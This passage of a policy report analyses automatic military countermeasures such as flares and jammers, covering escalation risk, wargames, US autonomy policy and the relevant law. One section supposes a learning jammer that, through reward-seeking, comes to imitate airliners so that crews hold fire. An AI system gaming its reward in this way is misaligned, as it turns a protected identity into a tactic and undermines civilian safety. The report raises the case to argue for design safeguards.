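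Two more disputes in 2026 concerned close flying, but the published accounts included no flares. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) said that on 4 March a Chinese navy helicopter rolled towards an Australian one over the Yellow Sea and forced it to take evasive action. The Straits Times' *China rebuts Australia's claim of 'unsafe' army chopper incident* reported that China called its crew's actions "legitimate, reasonable and professional" and complained of close-in reconnaissance. CNA's *China, Philippines trade accusations over South China Sea aircraft encounter* (2026) reported that the two countries accused each other in October over another fighter encounter.

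None of these encounters led to shooting. The governments' statements suggest several reasons. The affected aircraft survived, and their crews did not retaliate. Australia complained to China and usually waited at least a day before going public, with delays of ten days in 2022 and two in 2024. A government can wait that long when nobody has been killed. However, these are only the encounters that governments chose to publicise, and in all of them a crew could choose not to respond.

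An automatic dispenser would take that choice away. A missile detector on the helicopter might have mistaken the burning flares for a rocket motor and released the helicopter's own flares close to the fighter. The Chinese pilot could reasonably have taken this as a reply to his threat. Crews who fly near China have also seen pilots use flares to intimidate them, so they are likely to assume that any release is deliberate. A government that truthfully blamed its machine for a release might not be believed.

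### Half an hour of radar illumination

A dispute between Japan and China in December 2025 is closer to the situation an automatic jammer would face, because it began with a radar. On 6 December, J-15 fighters from the Chinese aircraft carrier Liaoning directed their radars at Japanese F-15 fighters south-east of Okinawa. The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Radar Illumination of JASDF Aircraft by Chinese Military Aircraft* (2025) gives the times as about 16:32 to 16:35 for one F-15 and 18:37 to 19:08 for another. Japan called the illumination a dangerous act that went beyond what safe flight required.

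China at first avoided the question of the radar. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on Japan's Accusation* (2025), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs blamed Japanese fighters for close-in reconnaissance and for disrupting Chinese training, rejected Japan's protest, and lodged protests of its own. On 8 December, according to the Jiji Press report *China Claims Radar Lock-On Conducted for Search Purposes*, a spokesman said that carrier aircraft of all countries commonly switch on their search radars during flight training.

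Analysts at NIDS, a research institute of Japan's defence ministry, called China's successive statements increasingly contradictory. The statements were certainly evasive, but China's later explanation could be true. Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, pointed out that a fighter's radar both searches and aims, and that a pilot who detects its beam cannot clearly tell which it is doing. In Japan Ministry of Defense's *Remarks by Defense Minister against China's Claims on the Radar Incident* (2025), he argued that a pilot searching the area for safety would not illuminate another aircraft intermittently in this way. But a sweeping search radar also illuminates any one aircraft at intervals, so an intermittent beam does not show whether the radar was searching or aiming. The receivers' recordings might show this, but Japan's statements do not include them.

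The two governments also disagreed about whether China had given notice. An account run by Chinese state television published what it said was a radio message about the training, according to The Star's *China told Japan about air drills but not in enough detail* (2025). The Japan Ministry of Defense (2025) acknowledged that one of its ships had received a short message that flight training was about to start, but said that the message did not give the scale or area of the training and that China had issued no formal notice to pilots. The carrier launched and recovered aircraft about 100 times over two days, according to Naval News' *Japan Protests After Chinese J-15 Figthers Lock Radar on JASDF Jets* (2025).

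A Japanese pilot, or his jammer, would have received the same signal whether the illumination was a planned show of force or Chinese pilots were only searching. A planned show of force would have been deliberate escalation, while any escalation from a search would have been inadvertent. *China's Radar Illumination and Information Releases as a Hybrid Warfare Operation* (2026), from the Japanese research institute RIPS, takes the view that it was planned and treats the illumination and the publicity as parts of one operation.

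By Japan's account, its pilots stayed calm, kept beyond visual range and did not use their own radars against the Chinese fighters. This restraint probably did more than any official channel to keep the incident from escalating, although the account comes from one side. Newsday reported that Japan's government would not say whether anyone had used the Japan-China defence hotline. Adnkronos' *Japan-China Hotline Seen Not Functioning after Radar Incident* quotes a senior Japanese officer who doubted that a working line would have prevented the incident: "Even if we can communicate (with the Chinese side), things will happen."

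If the F-15s had carried jammers set to respond automatically to any fighter radar that appeared to be tracking them, the jammers would have started within a second or two at 16:32, and perhaps repeatedly between 18:37 and 19:08. Chinese aircraft were landing on a carrier at the time, and its captain would have had to decide whether the jamming was meant to cover an attack. Against a radar-guided missile fired from 40 km, as in the earlier example, the Japanese crews would have had about 25 seconds to approve a response, so they lost very little protection by waiting.

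A force that detects a radar may attack it rather than hold fire. In June 1998 an American F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at an Iraqi missile site. The Pentagon said the site's radar had locked on to British aircraft. The pilot was enforcing a no-fly zone over a country that American forces had fought seven years earlier. To predict how an opponent will react, planners should therefore consider recent relations between the two countries as well as the signal.

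### A hypothetical exchange between two automatic systems

In these encounters at least one side could choose to wait. In the following exchange, which uses invented times, neither side can. An aircraft is patrolling 60 km from a foreign missile battery in peacetime. Its jammer and the battery's radar both run fixed programs and work as designed, and neither government intends to fight.

| Time | What happens | How the other side's program classifies it |
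|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The radar begins tracking the aircraft to identify it | A missile radar has chosen a target |
| 1 s | The aircraft jams the radar | Hostile interference |
| 2.5 s | The radar raises its power and changes mode to see through the jamming | Preparation to fire |
| 3.5 s | The aircraft jams harder and releases chaff | The start of an attack |
| 5 s | The battery's computer assigns a missile to the aircraft and asks its crew for permission to fire | |

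Five seconds after a routine identification, the battery's crew see a recommendation to shoot down an aircraft that their computer has labelled an attacker. Jamming a tracking radar is an ordinary defence, and so is raising the radar's power to overcome the jamming.

The commander's order arrives after a minute, twelve times as long as the whole exchange, if the crew need 5 seconds to read the alert and 15 to report it, and the commander takes 20 to ask questions, 10 to decide and 10 to pass on the order. The aircraft's pilot can intervene sooner. If he reacts in 2 seconds, he can switch the jammer off 3 seconds into the exchange, after the radar has changed mode but before the aircraft releases chaff. If he is busy and takes 4 seconds, the battery's computer will already have recommended firing.

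With the missile speed and delays assumed in the earlier example, the crew would still have had 45 seconds to decide after an actual launch from 60 km. Automatic jamming therefore brought almost no benefit, and it left no time for a person to notice that nobody had fired.

Neither side could have found the problem by testing its own equipment, because whether the exchange grows depends on how both sides respond. Suppose that whenever the radar strengthens its signal by one unit, the aircraft strengthens its jamming by *a* units, and that for each of those units the radar adds another *b*. One full round multiplies the original rise by *a* × *b*. If *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.7, the product is 0.84, and after ten rounds the rise is about 17 per cent of the original. If the battery's owner then installs new software that makes *b* = 0.9, the product is 1.08, and after ten rounds the rise is more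 than twice the original, even though nothing on the aircraft has changed.

The signals cannot grow for ever, because real transmitters have a maximum power. But a program that has reached its maximum can respond further only by other means, such as decoys or weapons. A learning jammer would make the outcome still harder to predict, because *a* could change during the flight. The jammer might also count the radar's rise in power as a failure and try something new, which the battery's program would be even less likely to classify as self-defence.

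There is no well-documented public case of two automatic electronic systems driving each other towards a shooting, so this danger is inferred. Governments also tolerate a great deal of jamming. Those around the Baltic complained to the UN about interference with thousands of flights but did not attack the transmitters. South Korea has repeatedly accused North Korea of jamming satellite navigation since 2010 and has responded mainly with protests. These cases suggest that ministers with days to think will show restraint, but they are weaker evidence of what a battery commander will do with only a minute to decide, after losing sight of a nearby aircraft whose target may be the battery.

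### Speed and the fear of it

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on American policy for autonomous weapons, has made the best-known argument about machine speed. In his report on autonomous weapons and operational risk, published by the Washington think tank CNAS, he assumes that the weapon performs its basic functions under most conditions, then asks what happens when it meets a situation its designers did not foresee.

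Scharre's main comparison is with automated trading. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by nearly a tenth within minutes as trading programs reacted to each other, then recovered most of the loss. Exchanges could cancel some of the trades afterwards, and regulators introduced automatic halts for individual shares. Scharre calls the military equivalent a "flash war" and points out that no referee could stop it or reverse its results.

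The comparison explains the mechanism well, but it is a poor guide to how often a flash war would happen. Trading programs interact millions of times a day, while a military aircraft might encounter a particular missile radar a few times a year, so there are fewer chances for something to go wrong and far fewer for engineers to find the faults. Scharre is mainly concerned with weapons that kill. A jammer that reacts wrongly disturbs the opponent's radar, but somebody or something still has to decide to shoot.

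Supporters of automatic defence argue that a non-lethal response can prevent a shooting. A crew that trusts its flares and jammer can wait to see what the other side does, whereas a crew without defences may feel it has to fire first. In July 2019, American forces on the assault ship USS Boxer reportedly used a jammer to bring down an Iranian drone that had come close to the ship. Iran denied losing a drone, and no fighting followed. The case fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because a person ordered the response and nobody can know whether the ship would otherwise have opened fire. Good defences may also encourage crews to fly closer to danger, which would cancel some of the benefit.

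In "When Speed Kills", a 2019 journal article, the American political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the fear of losing quickly could make a crisis less stable before any machine has acted. A government that expects a faster opponent to defeat it within hours may strike first, or hand decisions to its own machines sooner than it would like. Horowitz also saw a restraint on this, because commanders dislike weapons whose behaviour they cannot predict or control.

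*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) discusses a related pressure within armed forces. As combat gets faster, it could demand faster reactions than people can manage, which would make the operators who are meant to supervise a weapon a liability. The article's example is the Phalanx gun. Horowitz's fear applies more to a wide jamming campaign that could blind a country's air defences than to flares, because nobody expects to lose a war because of an adversary's flares.

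### The RAND wargame

A wargame puts people in an invented crisis and records what they decide. RAND, a policy research organisation, used one in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) to explore what might happen when many of the forces involved are autonomous. The study's lead author, Yuna Wong, described the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had artificial intelligence and autonomous systems.

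The speed of these systems led to unintended escalation. Wong said that the machines escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve. With a jammer, this signal would be unreliable, because an opponent can't see the jammer's autonomy setting and would learn of the change only when the jammer responded.

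RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals between opponents, especially those meant to calm things down. In December 2025, for example, the Japanese pilots signalled restraint by keeping their distance and leaving their radars off. A program that looks only for threatening transmissions would have nothing to detect in that silence. Its designers could program it to treat silence as a good sign, but silence can mislead it, just as it can mislead a learning jammer.

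The game supports the claim that machine speed can cause unintended escalation, but it cannot show how often this would happen. RAND called the study exploratory and recommended more games. The players responded to one invented future and knew that nobody would die. RAND's summary also concerns autonomous military systems in general, so applying its findings to a jammer or a flare dispenser requires a further inference.

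*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports on a later set of crisis simulations, run as a randomised trial in early 2023. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security, and CSIS varied how much they knew about a rival power's use of AI. Their knowledge had no observable effect on the strategies they chose, which counts against the broader claim that a rival's AI is alarming in itself. The result does not contradict RAND's findings, because the trial tested what people do with knowledge about a rival and did not put two fast machines against each other.

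Journalists' accounts of wargames need similar care. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a 2026 article for Vox, Joshua Keating describes a Stanford game in which an AI-enabled defensive system causes a crisis over Taiwan to escalate out of control. That event was scripted, so the game can show how people respond to such a crisis, but it is not evidence that a defensive system would cause one.

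### When nobody dies

The designers of the RAND game had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. The moment Wong remembered most was when the first people died, and she said that it was "a different game after that". This supports the main argument that automatic defence can calm a crisis, because a government has less reason to retaliate if a machine saves its crew. The Forge, an Australian defence website, records a version of this view, that autonomous systems are not escalatory because they put fewer military personnel at risk.

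The absence of deaths seems to have mattered in at least one real case. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike after hearing that it might kill 150 people, which he thought out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. This is his own account, and he may have had other reasons. He would have found that argument much harder to make if the aircraft had carried a crew.

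Deaths do not always lead to retaliation. The United States accepted Iraq's explanation that its attack on USS Stark, which killed 37 sailors, was a mistake. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance aircraft, and the Chinese pilot died. China held the American crew for 11 days before the two governments settled the matter by negotiation. In both cases the governments had strong reasons to avoid a fight. Saving a crew therefore lowers the pressure to retaliate by an amount that depends on how much the government already wants a conflict.

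Releases bring this benefit only when they save someone. Nearly every alarm in a peacetime encounter is false, so almost no release there would save anyone. The argument that releases calm a situation is therefore weakest in peacetime, when governments most want to stay calm.

### Radars that also warn of nuclear attack

Many satellites, radars and communication links support both conventional operations and nuclear warning or command, so a jammer may disturb receivers that serve both. "Escalation through Entanglement", a 2018 article by James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, describes the danger. A country might attack or interfere with one of these systems only to win a conventional battle. The owner would lose part of its ability to see or respond to a nuclear attack, and might conclude that the opponent was preparing one. It could then disperse its nuclear forces to protect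 them, which the opponent might see as preparation for a strike.

The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review stated that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons in response to a major non-nuclear attack on its warning systems. An opponent planning to jam one of these systems would have to guess whether the United States would count jamming as an attack.

On 23 May 1967, radio noise from the Sun disrupted all three American radar sites that watched the Arctic for Soviet missiles. Officers suspected Soviet jamming, which they would have regarded as an act of war. The Air Force began preparing extra aircraft for launch but stopped when its space weather forecasters identified the Sun as the cause. It mattered that people had enough time to find the right explanation and that someone on duty knew about solar storms.

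An aircraft's self-protection jammer is unlikely to cause such a crisis, because its transmissions are brief and the large radars that watch for ballistic missiles mostly use different frequencies. Acton's argument applies more strongly to support jamming and to the jamming of satellites. The difficult cases are radars that defend against aircraft and also pass information to a missile warning network. A threat library may identify such a radar correctly but omit its role in missile warning. Intelligence staff can add that information, and the people who set the standing limits can then forbid automatic jamming of the radar.

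The Arms Control Association reports that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's centre for AI, strongly favoured using AI throughout the department but called nuclear command and control the "one area where I pause". AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, but that miscalculation, arms racing and machine speed could make people more likely to choose war. A jammer poses much the same danger, because it would give frightened people a misleading picture and little time to correct it.

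### Making a response easier to read

Governments can reduce misreading without an opponent's agreement. CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop game about encounters between uncrewed American and Chinese aircraft and ships. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their own machines even if China refused to join or broke its promises (Breaking Defense, 2024). Nobody has tested this judgement in a real crisis.

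For countermeasures, such a rule might be that in peacetime a country's aircraft will not release flares near foreign aircraft unless they detect a missile. A foreign crew who knew the rule, and had seen aircraft follow it, would have some reason to treat a single unexpected release as an error. But publishing the rule would reveal to opponents what triggers a release, so it could describe the general behaviour and keep the sensor settings secret.

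A mistaken release also needs a quick explanation. In the hypothetical exchange, the battery's commander took a minute to decide. A message sent through two defence ministries would almost certainly arrive too late, but the aircraft's crew could take about ten seconds to say on an open radio frequency that the release was a mistake. They would need to have permission before the flight, and their radio would have to work through their own jamming. Crews of ships and aircraft can often talk to each other even when their governments are in dispute, as the crews of the Chinese and Japanese warships did on the day of the radar dispute.

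## Checking the law and policy that apply

A response can be well timed and easy to interpret but still be unlawful, or come from equipment that nobody properly approved. National policy determines who must approve the equipment. International law limits how it may be used, and some of that law also applies in peacetime. The United States has published the most detailed policy, which treats most automatic countermeasures more leniently than other autonomous weapons.

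### Is it an autonomous weapon under American policy?

The main text is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A system still counts if an operator can override it. The definition depends on what the system can do, not how its software works, so a fixed program can qualify just as a learning system can. The directive also covers non-lethal force and non-kinetic force, which works by means other than physical impact, such as a radio signal.

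The directive may not cover an automatic jammer, although one seems to fit because it selects a radar and acts on it. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system, but does not specify whether a jammer or a flare dispenser is a weapon. If neither is, a transport aircraft that carries only flares is not covered, but the same dispenser on a gunship may be.

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* gives the best clue to whether a jammer can be a weapon. It listed "some forms of electronic attack" as an example of the non-lethal, non-kinetic force that autonomous weapons could use against materiel (equipment, not people). The example would make no sense if the department thought a jammer could never be a weapon. The department probably wrote "some forms" because its definition of electronic attack also includes anti-radiation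 missiles, which explode. The 2023 version drops the example but keeps the category, and nothing else in it suggests that the department meant to exclude jammers.

A system counts as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which it is meant to act as an autonomous weapon. If a dispenser like the AN/ALE-47 is a weapon at all, its automatic setting makes it an autonomous one, even if the crew always uses consent mode.

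### The exemption from senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Paragraph 1.2.d lists the exceptions. One covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed platform against an attack that leaves little time to respond or involves many weapons at once. A similar exception covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles. Paragraph 1.2.d(4) exempts autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

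The table shows how the wording seems to apply, assuming that each item counts as a weapon.

| System | Paragraph that probably applies | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispenser that can only propose a release | 1.2.d(1), semi-autonomous weapons | No |
| Automatic anti-missile gun on a crewed ship, with an operator supervising | 1.2.d(2), defence of crewed platforms | No |
| Automatic flares on a crewed helicopter | 1.2.d(2) or 1.2.d(4) | No |
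| Automatic jammer defending an uncrewed aircraft | 1.2.d(4), perhaps also 1.2.d(3) | No |
| Stand-off jammer that works alone over a wide area | 1.2.d(4) | No |
| Anti-radiation missile that chooses its own targets during a strike | None | Yes, unless an earlier approval covers it |

A lawyer could dispute that flares are non-kinetic, because they are burning objects. The exception for crewed platforms requires an operator who can stop the engagement before it does unacceptable damage, but the crew cannot recall a flare once it is released and can only prevent the next release.

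The exemption in paragraph 1.2.d(4) is much broader than the usual argument for automatic release. It applies even without an incoming missile, a shortage of time, a supervising operator or anyone on board. It covers jammers that can disturb receivers hundreds of kilometres away for hours as well as those that protect a single helicopter for a few seconds, and learning systems as well as fixed programs.

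The paragraph also has a drafting problem. It covers force applied "in accordance with" Directive 3000.03E, but that directive, the Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013), excludes jamming, electromagnetic deception, and radio-frequency and infrared countermeasures. On a strict reading, a jammer cannot qualify for the exemption because it cannot comply with a policy that does not apply to it. On a looser reading, a jammer has to comply with the policy only where the policy applies.

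The looser reading is more plausible because the 2012 text named electronic attack as an example. But it leaves a gap, because developers of non-lethal weapons must study the full range of effects on people before anyone uses the weapon in operations, while developers of jammers do not have to. Anyone who relies on the exemption should get a lawyer's view in writing.

The policy also defines non-lethal weapons by what they are designed and mainly used for, and accepts that they may sometimes kill. Even if the chaff fired on 25 May 1982 did send two missiles towards Atlantic Conveyor, a reviewer using this kind of definition could still have called the chaff non-lethal.

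### What still applies without senior review

An exempt system does not need the three officials' approval, but the rest of the directive still applies. Its design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The system must complete each engagement within a time and area that match their intentions, and if it can't, it must stop or request operator input. This requirement is a basis in policy for the standing limits. The system must also go through testing, and its controls must clearly indicate which actions the operator performs and which are automatic. The Chinook's switch would probably not have met that last requirement, because its SEMI and AUTO positions did the same thing.

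Lawyers must review each acquisition or modification against domestic and international law. Officials should also record why a system qualifies for an exemption, once before formal development and again before fielding. Someone judging a past release should ask for those two documents early, because they show what use the officials intended.

Commanders need senior approval to use an exempt system in a way that its exemption does not cover. Suppose a unit connects a jammer to an automatic gun, so that the gun fires at any drone that keeps flying despite the jamming. The combined system applies lethal force, so paragraph 1.2.d(4) no longer covers it.

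Before development starts, the three officials in the senior review must verify that the design and planned use take account of "risks to non-targets". For a jammer, non-targets include airliners, weather radars and friendly receivers within range. No equally specific check applies to systems exempt from the senior review, so the reviewer should check whether they take account of these risks anyway.

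The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when a military need is urgent. In 2012, the Department of Defense said that such a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver paragraph omits this, but the separate duty to carry out legal reviews remains. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of waivers, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

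### What changed in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a yearly review of it. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text, so anyone who relies on the 2023 paragraph numbers should first check the department's directives website.

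The memorandum requires the update to follow a policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while keeping AI reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action. After a burst of flares, operators can only correct what the system does next time. The memorandum also requires that the government know of and approve any material change a supplier makes to an AI system that forces depend on. This requirement would matter for emitter-recognition models like those that Lockheed Martin's engineers retrained between flights.

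The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than external regulators, accountable for AI. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, July 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions without replacing them. For countermeasures, the most useful update would be to state whether jammers and flare dispensers are weapons.

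The Pentagon had already revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April, without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the new doctrine envisages a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but it also warns against relying too heavily on AI and keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of operations in their area.

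Automatic flare dispensers have worked roughly this way for decades, though with fixed programs. The doctrine's passage on AI describes a possible future and does not authorise any particular jammer. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". That is compatible with automatic flares only if releasing them is not a critical decision, but a pilot flying beside a foreign fighter might consider it critical.

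In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that covered systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Such records would help explain why a learning jammer chose a particular response. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind the Senate text, is in line to chair the Senate committee from January 2027, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The proposal could therefore return if it fails this year.

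Britain's 2022 policy on military AI sets a principle rather than listing exemptions. It calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This gives a British reviewer more freedom to treat a wide-area jammer more strictly than a flare, but less certainty about what approval the jammer needs.

### When jamming counts as an attack in law

Engineers call jamming "electronic attack", but that name does not make it an attack in law. Additional Protocol I of 1977, the main treaty on the conduct of hostilities, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as binding custom.

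Most lawyers consider an operation an attack if its planners can expect it to kill or injure people or to damage objects, even if it uses only radio waves. A false navigation signal meant to fly an aircraft into a hillside would qualify, but noise that fills a radar's screen for a minute normally would not. Lawyers disagree about whether an operation that stops equipment from working without damaging it is an attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross favours a broad definition, but has observed that states have not traditionally regarded jamming radio communications as an attack.

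If a response is an attack, the people who plan it must do everything feasible to check that the target is military. They must choose means that limit harm to civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also cancel the attack if it becomes clear that they misjudged the target or the harm. An automatic system leaves no time for these judgements at the moment of release, so people have to make most of them beforehand, by setting the standing limits.

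Legal duties apply even to a response that is not an attack. The protocol requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, and all reasonable precautions at sea and in the air. A captain about to allow automatic chaff near a ferry therefore can't ignore the ferry just because chaff is not an attack. The law allows a ship to defend itself even if the diverted missile might hit someone else, but failing to move or warn the ferry when there was time counts against the captain.

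Article 36 of the protocol requires states to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The phrase is broad enough to include a jammer, even if a government does not call it a weapon. Lawyers can examine every stored response in a fixed program, but if a system composes its own signals in flight, they have to review the limits on what it may compose. They have to repeat the review when someone changes those limits or retrains the software.

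### Ruses, perfidy and invented signals

The law allows a great deal of deception. Additional Protocol I lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful ruses. Chaff that resembles a warship and a false echo that resembles a second bomber are both ruses. Armed forces have also long treated using the enemy's passwords as lawful.

Perfidy, a narrower idea, means leading an adversary to believe that the law protects you, or obliges you to protect them, with the intent to betray that belief. The protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary in this way. Its examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. Transmitting an airliner's identity from a fighter in order to approach and bomb a ship is perfidy. The case is less clear if the fighter transmits it only to escape a missile, because the deception may not kill, injure or capture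 anyone.

Other rules can apply even if nobody is hurt. The protocol also forbids improper use of the red cross and of the signals that identify medical units and transport. Those signals include a flashing blue light, a radio message and electronic identification. Members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio and telecommunications, agree in its constitution to prevent false distress, safety and identification signals.

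There is also a practical reason for jammers not to imitate airliners. Air defence crews hold their fire on an airliner because they trust its identity, and that trust is already fragile. In July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that was transmitting a civil code, killing 290 people. The crew had mistaken it for a fighter, and a person decided to fire. If crews learned that jammers imitate airliners, they would have another reason to doubt a real airliner's identity.

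A learning system could adopt this tactic without anyone intending it. Suppose an ordinary false echo makes a radar crew drop their track six times in ten, and an imitation of an airliner does so nine times in ten because the crew know they must not shoot at airliners. If each success earns a reward of 1, the jammer's scores for the two tactics settle near 0.6 and 0.9, and it comes to select the imitation more often. Its advantage then comes from the crew's obedience to the law. Perfidy requires intent, which a program does not have, so a court would have to ask what the designers and commanders knew. A commander who saw the tactic in a test and left it available would have a weak defence.

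To prevent this, designers should remove protected identities from the system's options, so that it cannot choose one however high it scores. A penalty in the reward is not enough. If designers subtract 0.2 for each use of a protected identity, the airliner's score falls only to about 0.7, which is still higher than the ordinary echo's.

Software that builds signals from smaller parts could assemble a convincing imitation of a protected signal by accident, even if that signal has been removed from its menu. A separate check between the software and the transmitter can block any signal that resembles a distress call, an emergency beacon, a medical identification, or the identity of a civil ship or aircraft. This is easier than recognising hostile radars, because most of these formats are public and standardised. The check has to compare the signal itself, not the label the software gives it,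 because the label may not reveal an accidental imitation. For example, test equipment may have set off the false collision alerts near Washington in March 2025 without anyone meaning to imitate an aircraft.

### Interference in peacetime

In peacetime, an automatic response is more likely to break radio and aviation rules than to break the law of armed conflict. The ITU's constitution requires members to operate radio stations without causing harmful interference to other countries' services. Interference is harmful if it endangers a navigation or safety service, or seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts other radio services.

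Under Article 48, states keep "their entire freedom" over military radio installations, but these must still, so far as possible, follow the rules on helping those in distress and preventing harmful interference. "So far as possible" gives a government wide discretion during a real missile attack, but much less if its jammer disturbed airliners for an hour because of a false alarm, especially if a lower power setting would have been enough.

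The Chicago Convention of 1944, the basic treaty on civil aviation, mostly exempts military aircraft, but it requires states to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they make rules for their own military aircraft. A standing order that lets an automatic jammer transmit near an air route is close to such a rule, though the jammer's settings are not regulations in the usual sense. The convention leaves states at war free to act as belligerents, although the law of armed conflict then applies.

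International enforcement is weak. In October 2025, the assembly of the UN's civil aviation agency condemned Russia and North Korea for interfering with satellite navigation, but it cannot shut down a transmitter. A breach is more likely to lead to protests and claims for damages than to a court case. National law can be stricter, because a jammer on a home base also falls under domestic spectrum and aviation rules.

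### Whether the Geneva talks would reach a jammer

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. In November 2026, a conference in Geneva gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument. It left open whether the instrument would be legally binding, and even a binding one would apply only to states that joined it.

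The talks concern *lethal* autonomous weapon systems. Drafts the experts discussed in 2024 and 2025 described these as combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a person intervening. An automatic jammer might fit all of this except "lethal" and, perhaps, "weapon". Some delegations argue that lethality depends on how people use a weapon, so the word should not limit which systems an agreement covers.

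If the final text keeps the word "lethal" and states read it literally, it will not cover most self-protection jamming, chaff and flares. If negotiators drop the word, each government will have to decide whether a jammer is a weapon, a question the American directive also leaves open. The text is more likely to cover a combined system, such as a jammer that passes targets to an automatic gun. A buyer whose equipment will serve into the 2030s could reasonably keep the two parts separable, so that a new rule on one does not take both out of service.

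### The counter-drone memorandum and the case for lighter review

The Pentagon is meanwhile speeding up approval of counter-drone equipment, a large group of systems. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on the subject on 28 September 2026, and the department announced it in early October. A spokesperson said that the threat from drones is developing quickly and that the task force responsible for countering them will not put up with "a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). The department later replaced the text (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so reviewers should work from the corrected copy.

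ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the main changes. Officials must weigh the risk of delay against the risk of use, accept another service's earlier approval as evidence, and issue interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take about 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need.

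The department will also support Project Spectrum Strike, an automated tool that uses AI to coordinate and authorise the government's use of radio frequencies. It could make jamming safer by finding conflicts that a hurried officer would miss, but it can protect only the users listed in its data. Clearing a frequency is different from deciding to jam. According to the official release in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memorandum leaves the rules on operational use unchanged. It gets jammers to bases sooner without giving any machine new permission to transmit.

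One argument for lighter review is that delay can lose aircraft. In the earlier example, flares saved 4.75 aircraft in 100,000 flight hours. If a fleet flies that much in a year, a review that delays the flares by six months loses about 2.4 aircraft, and one that takes 10 days loses about 0.13. Three senior officials also could not approve every update to a threat library, and the response to a new radar may be out of date by the time they meet. The effects of most jamming end when the transmitter stops, so a mistake is usually easier to undo than a wrongly fired missile. These arguments are persuasive in wartime, but in peacetime, when opponents fire few or no missiles, the same delay loses almost no aircraft.

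Critics of lighter review can point out that programmes do not always follow the rules they already have. In October 2026 the audit office GAO published a survey of officials on 10 military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after fielding. The division that teaches those principles had filled three of its 10 authorised posts. According to Liang, the Pentagon's independent test office faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

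The survey is limited evidence because it covered only 10 of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage. Most of the 10 had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. The projects involved tasks such as identifying targets and processing surveillance, so the findings may not apply to jammers. Still, the findings weaken the assumption that a programme that does not go through senior review will be scrutinised as carefully at lower levels.

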